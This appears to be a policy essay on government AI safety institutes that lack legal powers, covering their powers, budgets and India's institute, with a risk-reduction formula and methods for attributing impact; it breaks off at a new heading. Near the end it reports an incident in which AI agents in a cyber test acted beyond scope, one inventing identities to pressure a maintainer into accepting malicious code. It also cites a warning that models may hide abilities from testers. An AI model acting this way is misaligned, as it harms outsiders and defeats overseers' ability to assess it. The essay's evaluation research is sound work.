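# How government AI safety institutes without legal powers might reduce catastrophic risk

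## What AI safety institutes are and which powers they lack

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have followed. The staff, mostly researchers and engineers, run experiments on models from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable systems. They also publish testing methods, contribute to technical standards and advise ministers. Except for one in Europe, the institutes have no legal power to make a developer do anything, and those without this power are called "non-regulatory institutes".

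*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but not for AI policy as a whole. None had regulatory powers. Their work consisted of research, standards, and cooperation with other governments and industry, and evaluations were part of all three.

### What the institutes test for

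An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers choose a harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and break it into tasks that they can score. They give the model the tools that a real attacker would have, run each task repeatedly, and compare the results with those of human experts or earlier models. To test safeguards, they pose as hostile users and try to persuade or trick the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse. Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the public can use the model.

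According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether it had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether it could act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. More recently, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which only the developer holds. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use this gap to estimate how long only a few companies will have a dangerous ability.

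If a model completes a dangerous task in an evaluation, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they had.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. This scope comes from the declaration that governments signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit, which singled out deliberate misuse and unintended control problems in the most capable general-purpose models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Unfair lending decisions, biased hiring tools and faked videos of politicians are real harms that mostly fall outside this definition, though some of the newer institutes work mainly on them.

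### From Bletchley to the new names

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and made it the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the summit the government hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave.

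The idea of safety institutes then spread through diplomacy. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more than twenty countries endorsed such institutes as a means of international cooperation. India joined the ministerial statement, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, took this as a sign of political interest in an Indian institute.

Both founding institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST, and presented it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The new names signalled different priorities, but the institutes had no legal powers before the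 changes and gained none from them.

### Three powers, and who holds them

Debate about these bodies often turns on whether they have "teeth", a word that covers at least three separate legal powers.

The power of access is the power to obtain a model for testing. An institute without it can test only the models that developers choose to share, and only for as long as they allow. Research Professional News reported that in May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the British institute's staff but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models. Even without the power of access, an institute with enough computing equipment can download and test open-weight models, but only after their release.

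A disclosure power lets an institute require companies to provide information, such as the results of internal tests or an account of an accident. Without it, an institute may examine a model closely and still miss things the developer already knows.

The power to stop is the power to delay or halt a release. A government could grant either of the other two powers without this one. An institute that found a serious fault would then have to rely on persuasion, publicity or a regulator elsewhere in government.

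The table records the powers of the institute itself. Another part of the same government may hold more.

| Jurisdiction | Body and its home | Access | Disclosure | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No | No | No |
| United States | CAISI, in NIST, Department of Commerce | No | No | No |
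| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | No | No | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | No | No | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, formerly the Digital Trust Centre, in a university | No | No | No |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry department | No | No | No |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the federal industry department | No | No | No |
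| Kenya | Government representatives; no comparable institute when the international network began | No | No | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, under the electronics and IT ministry | No | No | No |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A safety institute can lack powers that other parts of its government hold. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The country's safety institute supplies expertise but cannot issue such orders.

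The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer still needs no prior approval to release a general-purpose model in Europe, so the Commission has to intervene to hold one back.

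The institutes' resources vary nearly as much as their powers. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists their budgets as of September 2024. The UK institute had started with over £100 million and a commitment to keep its yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25, and Congress decided its funding each year. Canada had set aside C$50 million over five years, Singapore's centre had received a S$50 million set-up grant in 2022, and the EU AI Office had begun with €46.5 million from existing budgets. These figures are two years old, so they show where the institutes started better than where they are now. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical employees, while the US institute had about a dozen staff in total in 2024.

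Differences this large affect which institutes write tests and which borrow them. Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and US to develop evaluations and others to adopt them. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' work. Borrowing is fairly easy because the UK institute has publicly released its testing software, Inspect. Small countries can also test models without waiting for the large ones. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Singapore, working from a converted research centre, had probed a frontier model for weaknesses by September 2024.

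Most of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises. India was not a member in July 2026.

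### India's institute in late 2026

Official accounts differ on the extent to which India's institute exists. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme to build up computing capacity, data, skills and startups. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (January 2025) announced that the mission would incubate the institute on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office assigns work to universities, research bodies and companies.

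In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, later extending the deadline to July. Each partner is to set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub assigns tasks according to the partner's expertise. Applicants had to bring their own infrastructure. Using existing laboratories makes sense for a country with strong technical universities and little money for this purpose, but it probably makes pre-release testing harder. A developer that gives the UK institute access to an unreleased model deals with one team inside one ministry, whereas in India it might have to trust several universities or private firms with its secrets.

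Published accounts disagree on whether India's AI safety institute has been set up. In November 2025, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) stated that the mission "has instituted" the institute to do research, draft standards and perform safety testing. Three months later, the government's Press Information Bureau, in its own *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed the institute among new bodies that the 2025 guidelines recommended establishing. In March 2026 the official magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work, but on 1 October an opinion piece was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Six days later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, told a conference that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution" (*India must be part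 of AI safety regulation talks*, Business Standard, 2026). Shrivastava was in the best position to know, and on that account India had a funded research programme and an invitation to partners under the institute's name, but the government had not yet formally constituted the institute.

India's AI safety institute also has a small budget. The IndiaAI Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar, which houses the institute, receives ₹20.46 crore (a little over $2 million) over five years, or about 0.2% of the mission's ₹10,371.92 crore, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). That sum covers every project in the pillar, so the institute's own share is smaller.

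None of these official accounts describes the institute testing a frontier model. The first eight projects, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) listed for parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), deal mainly with bias, privacy, explanation and auditing. The project closest to an evaluation of advanced models is a framework for assessing transparency and risk in large language models. Another, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, studies "machine unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, which might one day help to remove dangerous knowledge. No project title mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the October conference that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of test tasks. The institute's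 mandate does include safety testing, and the newer projects, whose details are unpublished, may include such tests, but the public record shows no Indian counterpart to the British testing programme.

In practice the institute's role is clearly only advisory, though the government has been reluctant to say so. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would be an adviser and not a regulator. In MeitY's answer, the minister listed the mission's achievements and did not address the question. The tasks that PIB lists are all advisory: research, draft standards, testing methods, international collaboration, and technical guidance to regulators and industry. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), ministry sources said in September 2026 that a duty to report AI safety incidents to the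 authorities already exists. Such a duty gives the state some power to require disclosure after an accident, but it does not give the institute a right to see a model or a company's test results beforehand.

### Why governments chose a body without powers

Institutes without legal powers were attractive partly because they could start work quickly. A body that can fine companies or block products needs procedures, appeals and lawyers, and creating one starts a political fight. Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from avoiding this by staying small, hiring specialists and keeping out of disputes over an economically important industry. The early record of the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers, fits their argument. The Centre for Future Generations found that the office still had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, whereas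 the UK body had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. But the EU office also grew out of an existing bureaucracy, and the comparison cannot show how much of the delay came from that and how much from its enforcement role.

Governments were also unsure what to regulate. The Centre for Future Generations describes the institutes as suited to a "reactive" strategy, in which a state gathers information about a fast-moving technology before acting. The strategy works only if the state can then act quickly, and an institute can help by having people and tests ready.

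An institute without legal powers can still have some leverage over companies. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused risked stricter rules later. This leverage depends on companies believing that the government might regulate them. The UK, with its large market and established research staff, can make that threat credible more easily than Kenya can, and any government that keeps promising not to regulate makes it less credible.

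Another reason not to give the institutes legal powers was that regulators already existed. A British government witness told a parliamentary committee that the UK institute complements existing regulators and talks regularly to Ofcom, the communications regulator. India's drafting committee concluded that current laws could address many AI risks, though it called for a review of the gaps, and it adopted "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles. Indian industry had also pressed for a light approach, and an advisory body was the option least likely to alarm it. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Rudra Chaudhuri reported that companies feared an institute would become "another bureaucratic address" for them to deal with.

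India is mainly a deployer of AI, meaning that its banks, hospitals and ministries use models that foreign companies have built. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs an Indian technology firm, argued that a blanket AI law would burden local startups, and that binding rules belong at the point of use, in areas such as credit, hiring and public services. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wanted a regulator for high-risk and frontier AI that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. The two disagree mainly about where between development and use the danger arises. Rules for deployers deal well with biased loan decisions but do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that person need not go through an Indian bank or ministry.

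The Indian government has begun to shift its position on AI regulation. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry (MeitY), said in July 2026 that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some frontier models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the paper was late by 6 December and that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in the models.

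## How an institute's work could reduce risk, and how to test the claim

An institute without legal powers can reduce risk only if someone else acts on its work. A theory of change states, step by step, how an organisation's work is supposed to cause the result it wants. NPC's *Theory of Change 10 Steps* (2019), a guide for charities, treats it as a way for people to make their beliefs about their work explicit so they can examine them. For a safety institute, this means stating who will learn of a finding, what they will do about it, and why that makes a catastrophe less likely.

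### Outputs and outcomes

The Indian institute's mandate covers research, draft standards and testing methods, but an institute could do all of these without anyone changing a decision as a result. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an Oxford workshop at which experts suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties. These functions could also be carried out without affecting anyone's decisions.

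Evaluators of aid programmes separate what an organisation produces from what changes as a result. In the glossary of ALNAP, a network for humanitarian agencies, outputs are a project's products and services, while outcomes can include changes in actions, policies and practices. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) adds impact, the final result to which outcomes contribute. A safety institute's test report is an output. If a developer strengthens a safeguard because of the report, that decision is an outcome, and the impact is a lower chance of catastrophe.

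One project at the UK's AI Security Institute shows the difference between outputs and outcomes. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how staff wrote a set of questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, and put them to several models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The questions and grades are outputs. The institute tells developers about the gaps it finds, and it would be an outcome if a developer then retrained its model to refuse.

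Institutes can count their outputs much more easily than they can measure their effect on risk. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that it had evaluated 16 models. This figure is good evidence that the institute had a working testing programme, but it would be the same if every developer had ignored the results.

### The chain as a product

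Most theories of change for these institutes share four steps. The institute learns something new, the finding reaches someone able to act, that person acts, and the action would not have happened anyway. A simple formula combines them:

**R = q1 × q2 × q3 × q4 × e**

- q1 is the probability that the institute learns something important and new.
- q2 is the probability that the finding reaches someone able to act on it.
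- q3 is the probability that this person acts.
- q4 is the probability that the action would not have happened anyway.
- e is the share of the risk that the action removes.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. R is the share of the risk that the work removes on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute has a 0.5 chance of finding a serious new fault, a 0.6 chance of getting the finding to the right person, and a 0.3 chance that this person acts. Half of such actions would have happened anyway, and the action removes a fifth of the risk. The expected reduction is then R = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.009, or 0.9% of the risk. The product is small even though none of the steps is hopeless. The institute could still be worth funding if the harm is large enough.

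Doubling any of the five numbers doubles R, but the weakest step, here getting someone to act, has the most room to improve. Raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise R to 1.8%, and making action certain would raise it to 3%. Perfect delivery of findings would raise R only to 1.5%, because delivery already works more often than not. An institute with these numbers should probably spend its next budget increase on working with decision-makers before it hires more testers. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, similarly recommends using a theory of change to look for links where the chain seems to break.

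Institutes have had trouble with several of these steps. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the early access it requested to their latest models. That institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now lists pre-deployment access among its resources, so this obstacle has shrunk. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that a model may conceal its abilities from its testers. If it does, the institute may learn little even with full access. The same paper argues that testing tools give only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the findings.

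The steps also affect one another. Developers readily agree to cheap fixes, but their own engineers would probably have made them anyway, so q3 is high and q4 is low. Few companies would agree to delay a release by six months, but hardly any would have done so unprompted, so q3 is low and q4 is high. Secrecy creates a similar tension, because an institute can share its most alarming findings about weapons with the fewest people.

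For smaller institutes, the fourth step matters most. If Kenya's or Singapore's institute repeats a British test on the same model, it may get the right answer and change nothing, because the developer already knows the result. Smaller institutes are more likely to add something if they test what larger ones have missed, such as whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Swahili or Tamil.

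The formula leaves out harmful side effects. In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who had worked at the US institute, recalled a worry that people would mistake it for a safety certification agency, although it tested only for a few specific dangers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a reassuring test result leads a government to drop a precaution, and that dropping it raises the risk by 20%. The expected increase in risk is 1%, which more than cancels the 0.9% reduction in the example. Critics say institutes might also do harm by delaying binding laws.

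The formula also covers only one finding on one route. An institute may tell a developer, a regulator and a large customer about the same fault, but the developer can fix it only once, so the benefits of the three routes overlap. The benefits of repeated findings overlap too. If ten findings like the one in the example succeeded or failed independently, and each success removed a fifth of the remaining risk, they would remove about 8.6% of the risk on average. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the average would fall to about 4%. An institute that relies on one testing method and one sympathetic official is closer to the case where all ten succeed or fail together.

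### Who acts on the finding

An institute can try to persuade the developer directly by reporting a fault privately and letting the company decide what to do. This is fast and suits findings that need to stay secret, but the person who decides works for the company that would have to pay for any fix.

An institute can also inform others who have some power over the developer, such as ministers, regulators, customers or foreign governments. They may be more willing to act than the developer, but they usually know less about the model and need more time. The two routes can conflict. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) noted that institutes need good relationships with companies to get access to models. A company may share less if an institute keeps reporting its faults to regulators.

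An institute can also prepare for powers the government does not yet have, by training staff and developing tests that a future regulator could use. Most of the benefit comes later, if at all, although the ability to act has some value even if nobody uses it.

Some cases are hard to classify. For example, an institute might privately tell a developer how hostile users can get round a safeguard, and the developer might fix it within a week because its executives fear that parliament will pass a strict law if the fault becomes public. The institute persuaded the developer, since no one else received the finding, but the persuasion worked because of a power that parliament holds and has not used.

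Without the institute, the executives might not have known about the fault, and without the prospect of a law, they might have known and done nothing. If both are true, the fix needed both causes, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. A tally of benefits should therefore count the fix once, under persuasion, and record the prospect of a law as a condition that made action more likely. If that prospect disappeared and the chance of action fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the result in the invented example would be 0.3% instead of 0.9%. Preparing for later powers can strengthen the condition, because a law is a more credible threat when the state already employs people who could enforce it.

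In real cases a developer's motive is rarely so clear. Reich thought that companies accepted voluntary testing in the United States out of self-interest, because they could say that outsiders had checked their work and because the tests might reduce their legal liability after a disaster. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the White House had since launched a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and that industry leaders might be allowed to set up a self-regulatory organisation. A developer that now fixes a fault may be responding to the institute, the accord, its lawyers or its own engineers, and its executives may not know which mattered most.

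### What the institutes say they are for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the first official theory of change for such an institute. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It would not regulate, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. Ministers expected its evaluations to give early warning of the worst risks and help governments and companies make better-informed decisions. The paper explains well how the institute could identify risks. Because a government can foresee a disaster and still fail to prevent it, the theory also needs to explain how warnings would lead to prevention, and the paper is vaguer about this.

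A year later, Ilott and Leung made a slightly stronger claim, writing that evaluations give governments a basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene". They also described government plans to put the institute on a statutory footing, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no bill to make evaluations mandatory had passed by early 2026.

The fullest account of how an institute's work could reduce risk is in the AI Security Institute's research agenda, which lists three "routes to impact". The first, "state awareness", is to inform officials in Britain, the United States and elsewhere so that they can intervene. The second, "international protocols", is to turn findings into standards and best practices and try to get developers, deployers and governments to adopt them. The third is to act as an "independent technical partner to labs", testing models and suggesting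 fixes to their developers. The agenda does not list preparing for future legal powers as a separate route, though work on state awareness would contribute to it.

Changes in the UK government may have strengthened the first of these routes. In July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes* announced that responsibility for the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The institute also reports that its vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce on security. Findings should therefore reach the prime minister's advisers easily, which raises q2, though the people they advise may not act on the findings.

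The American statement has changed more. According to Reich, the original institute was meant to inform policymakers who might make rules, and it also tried to improve the science of testing and spread good practice. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's page for the institute, previously called CAISI, is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The institute's mission is to sign voluntary testing agreements and evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

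This is closer to a mandate than a theory of change, because it lists tasks but mostly leaves open who should act on the results. The instruction about foreign regulation could also make other institutes less effective. If Indian or Korean officials expect American opposition to a rule, they are less likely to act on a worrying finding about an American model.

### Why impact is hard to attribute

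Attributing a change to an institute means showing that the institute helped cause it. In its guidance on evaluating policy, the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government asks evaluators to establish what changed, by how much, and how far the policy was responsible. All three are difficult to determine when evaluating a safety institute.

Much of the evidence on whether institutes reduce risk is secret. The UK institute withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, and companies seldom explain why they changed a model. There are also few cases to study, since a handful of developers build the most capable models and only a few institutes test them before release. Researchers cannot observe what a developer would have done without an institute, and comparing models that an institute tested with models it did not test is misleading, because developers choose which ones to share.

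Counting catastrophes over time cannot show whether an institute reduces risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, an institute that removed 0.9% of this risk would lower it to 0.991%, a difference too small to detect even with centuries of records.

Evaluators can still investigate individual decisions. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) describes process tracing, a method for testing a causal claim in a single case. Evaluators work out what evidence they would expect if the claim were true and if it were false, then look for that evidence. The annex cites a study that used the method to test whether a civil society health campaign in Ghana had influenced government policy. Like these institutes, the campaigners had no power to order the decisions they wanted.

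A claim that fails a "hoop test" is probably false, but passing adds little support. Finding "smoking gun" evidence strongly supports a claim, though its absence proves little. "Straw in the wind" evidence shifts the odds only slightly either way. Evaluators can quantify these tests with Bayes' theorem. If p is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, the new probability is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

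The table applies this to the claim that an institute's report caused a developer to fix a fault. All the numbers are invented, including the starting probability of 30%.

| Evidence | Type of test | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Probability of claim if found | Probability of claim if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report arrived before the developer began the fix | Hoop | 99% | 70% | 38% | 1% |
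| An internal message gives the report as the reason for the fix | Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| The developer publicly thanks the institute | Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |

Outsiders most often see public thanks, which are weak evidence because a company has reasons to thank a government body whether or not it learned anything. The internal message would be almost conclusive, but few outsiders will ever see it. The calculation also depends on the probabilities evaluators choose, and the same evidence may fit a rival explanation. The UK government cautions that methods of this kind can support a causal claim but cannot measure the size of the effect precisely. They can therefore help to assess whether a finding changed a decision, but estimating e, the share of risk removed, still requires a judgement about the danger itself.

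Institutes could produce better evidence of their effect with little extra work. Before sharing its results, an institute could ask the developer to deposit a sealed list of the faults it already knows about and the fixes it plans. Comparing this list with the institute's report would show what was new to the developer, and a later check of the model would show what the developer changed. An auditor with security clearance could do the comparison and publish only the totals, without describing the faults.

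## Publishing test results

By publishing a test result, an institute can influence people it has never met. A bank may pick a different model, an insurer may charge more for cover, and investors may mark down the developer's shares. Journalists may press the developer for an explanation, and legislators or foreign governments may decide a rule is needed. The institute needs no legal powers for this, as long as it can test the model and is free to publish. In the formula from the previous section, publication raises q2, the probability that a finding reaches someone able to act, but does much less to make that person act.

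The argument rests on four premises: the finding is new to its readers, they can understand it without being engineers, they can compare it with the same finding about rival companies, and it bears on a choice they can make. The first three can hold without the fourth. For example, a hospital manager who reads that models are getting better at hacking has learned something true and clear, but may have no obvious decision to change.

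### Evidence from factories and restaurants

A 1986 US law required factories to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) compared companies' share returns on the day of publication with the returns expected from the movement of the whole market. The 436 listed companies in the sample lost about 0.3% more than expected that day, or $4.1 million each on average. Companies with many sites on the federal list of hazardous waste clean-ups lost less, probably because investors already knew they were polluters.

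*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industries. This suggests that a fall in share price can lead companies to pollute less, though companies with the worst figures may also have had the cheapest cuts available.

The restaurant evidence is more contested. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C on a card for the window. Cities in the county adopted the scheme at different times, and only some made displaying the card compulsory, so *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) could compare restaurants across places as well as before and after grading began. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and restaurants with an A gained roughly 6% in revenue. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell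 by 20% relative to the rest of California.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the question using more hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. Their results did not support the earlier finding that grading reduced admissions by 20%. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

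The re-analysis concerns illness, so it does not affect the evidence that diners and owners responded to the cards. Scores improved, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model to do better on a published test without making it safer.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared many such schemes in *Full Disclosure* and concluded that they work when the information fits into decisions people already make. Diners see a window card as they choose where to eat, and investors were trading shares on the day the pollution figures came out. The law also required factories to report and restaurants to admit inspectors, so the public could compare nearly all of them. An institute without legal powers can publish results only for the models it manages to obtain.

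AI also differs from restaurants in who bears the harm. Diners who ignore a C hygiene grade risk their own health, but a company that buys a model capable of helping with a weapon bears almost none of that risk, and it may see the underlying ability as a reason to buy. Customers will therefore probably respond to faults that hurt them, such as an AI agent that outsiders can hijack. For catastrophic misuse, the response has to come mainly from those who answer for harm to others, such as legislators, security agencies and perhaps insurers.

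### What the UK institute has published

For its first two years, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its results mainly to government and AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. The report covers cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

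Much of this was new to the public, and the institute wrote it for non-specialists. But its stated aim was a "shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public", which does not amount to a choice between products or policies. It is hard to identify a decision that followed from it.

General trends also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. This raised the implied yearly increase from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Two models released that spring exceeded even the faster rate.

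One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, and that sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating. An outside test was therefore relevant to an ongoing dispute.

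AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the other test, "The Last Ones", a model has to capture a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

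AISI could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended system, because the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Three successes in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is a better guide than the number of successes.

AISI later wrote that the jump in ability shown by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings, and the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly called for action. It is unclear how much the published evaluation contributed to this, because Anthropic had already publicised the danger and officials had their own sources. AISI probably helped most by making Anthropic's claim believable to people who suspected it was marketing.

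The evaluation also advised organisations to install updates, control access and join Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic security. Comparing sign-ups to the scheme before and after publication would be a simple way to see whether anyone took the advice.

### The gap between open and closed models

AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months has a more direct use, because defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. AISI treats the network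 result as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks.

If the gap held, an open model equal to Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jump. The first evidence was mixed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in July, just over three months after Mythos Preview was announced, but it averaged only 17 steps.

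Others had reached similar figures. In its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST also judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put the gap for open models at about 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks. This agreement makes the finding more credible, but it means defenders could have learned much the same thing without AISI.

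Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the finding to an international audience. AISI presented its result as support for advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already given. If a company brought forward its security spending because of the shorter gap, that would be good evidence for the theory, but companies rarely announce such reasons.

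### An incident report that drew a response

The clearest response by a developer followed AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, which disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. The institute had run one challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs it found 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

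Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company had made over the previous month and cites the AISI incident as one reason for them. In October, Anthropic published a detailed study of the model's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This is much better evidence than public thanks, because the company named the incident when it explained what it had changed. But it does not show whether publication caused the changes. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, and AISI was working with the company directly, so a private report might have led to the same changes. Publication still let outsiders see what had happened and compare it with the company's account, and it gave other testers a warning about their own methods.

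The episode also shows that testing can itself put outsiders at risk. AISI found no real-world harm from its test, but in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

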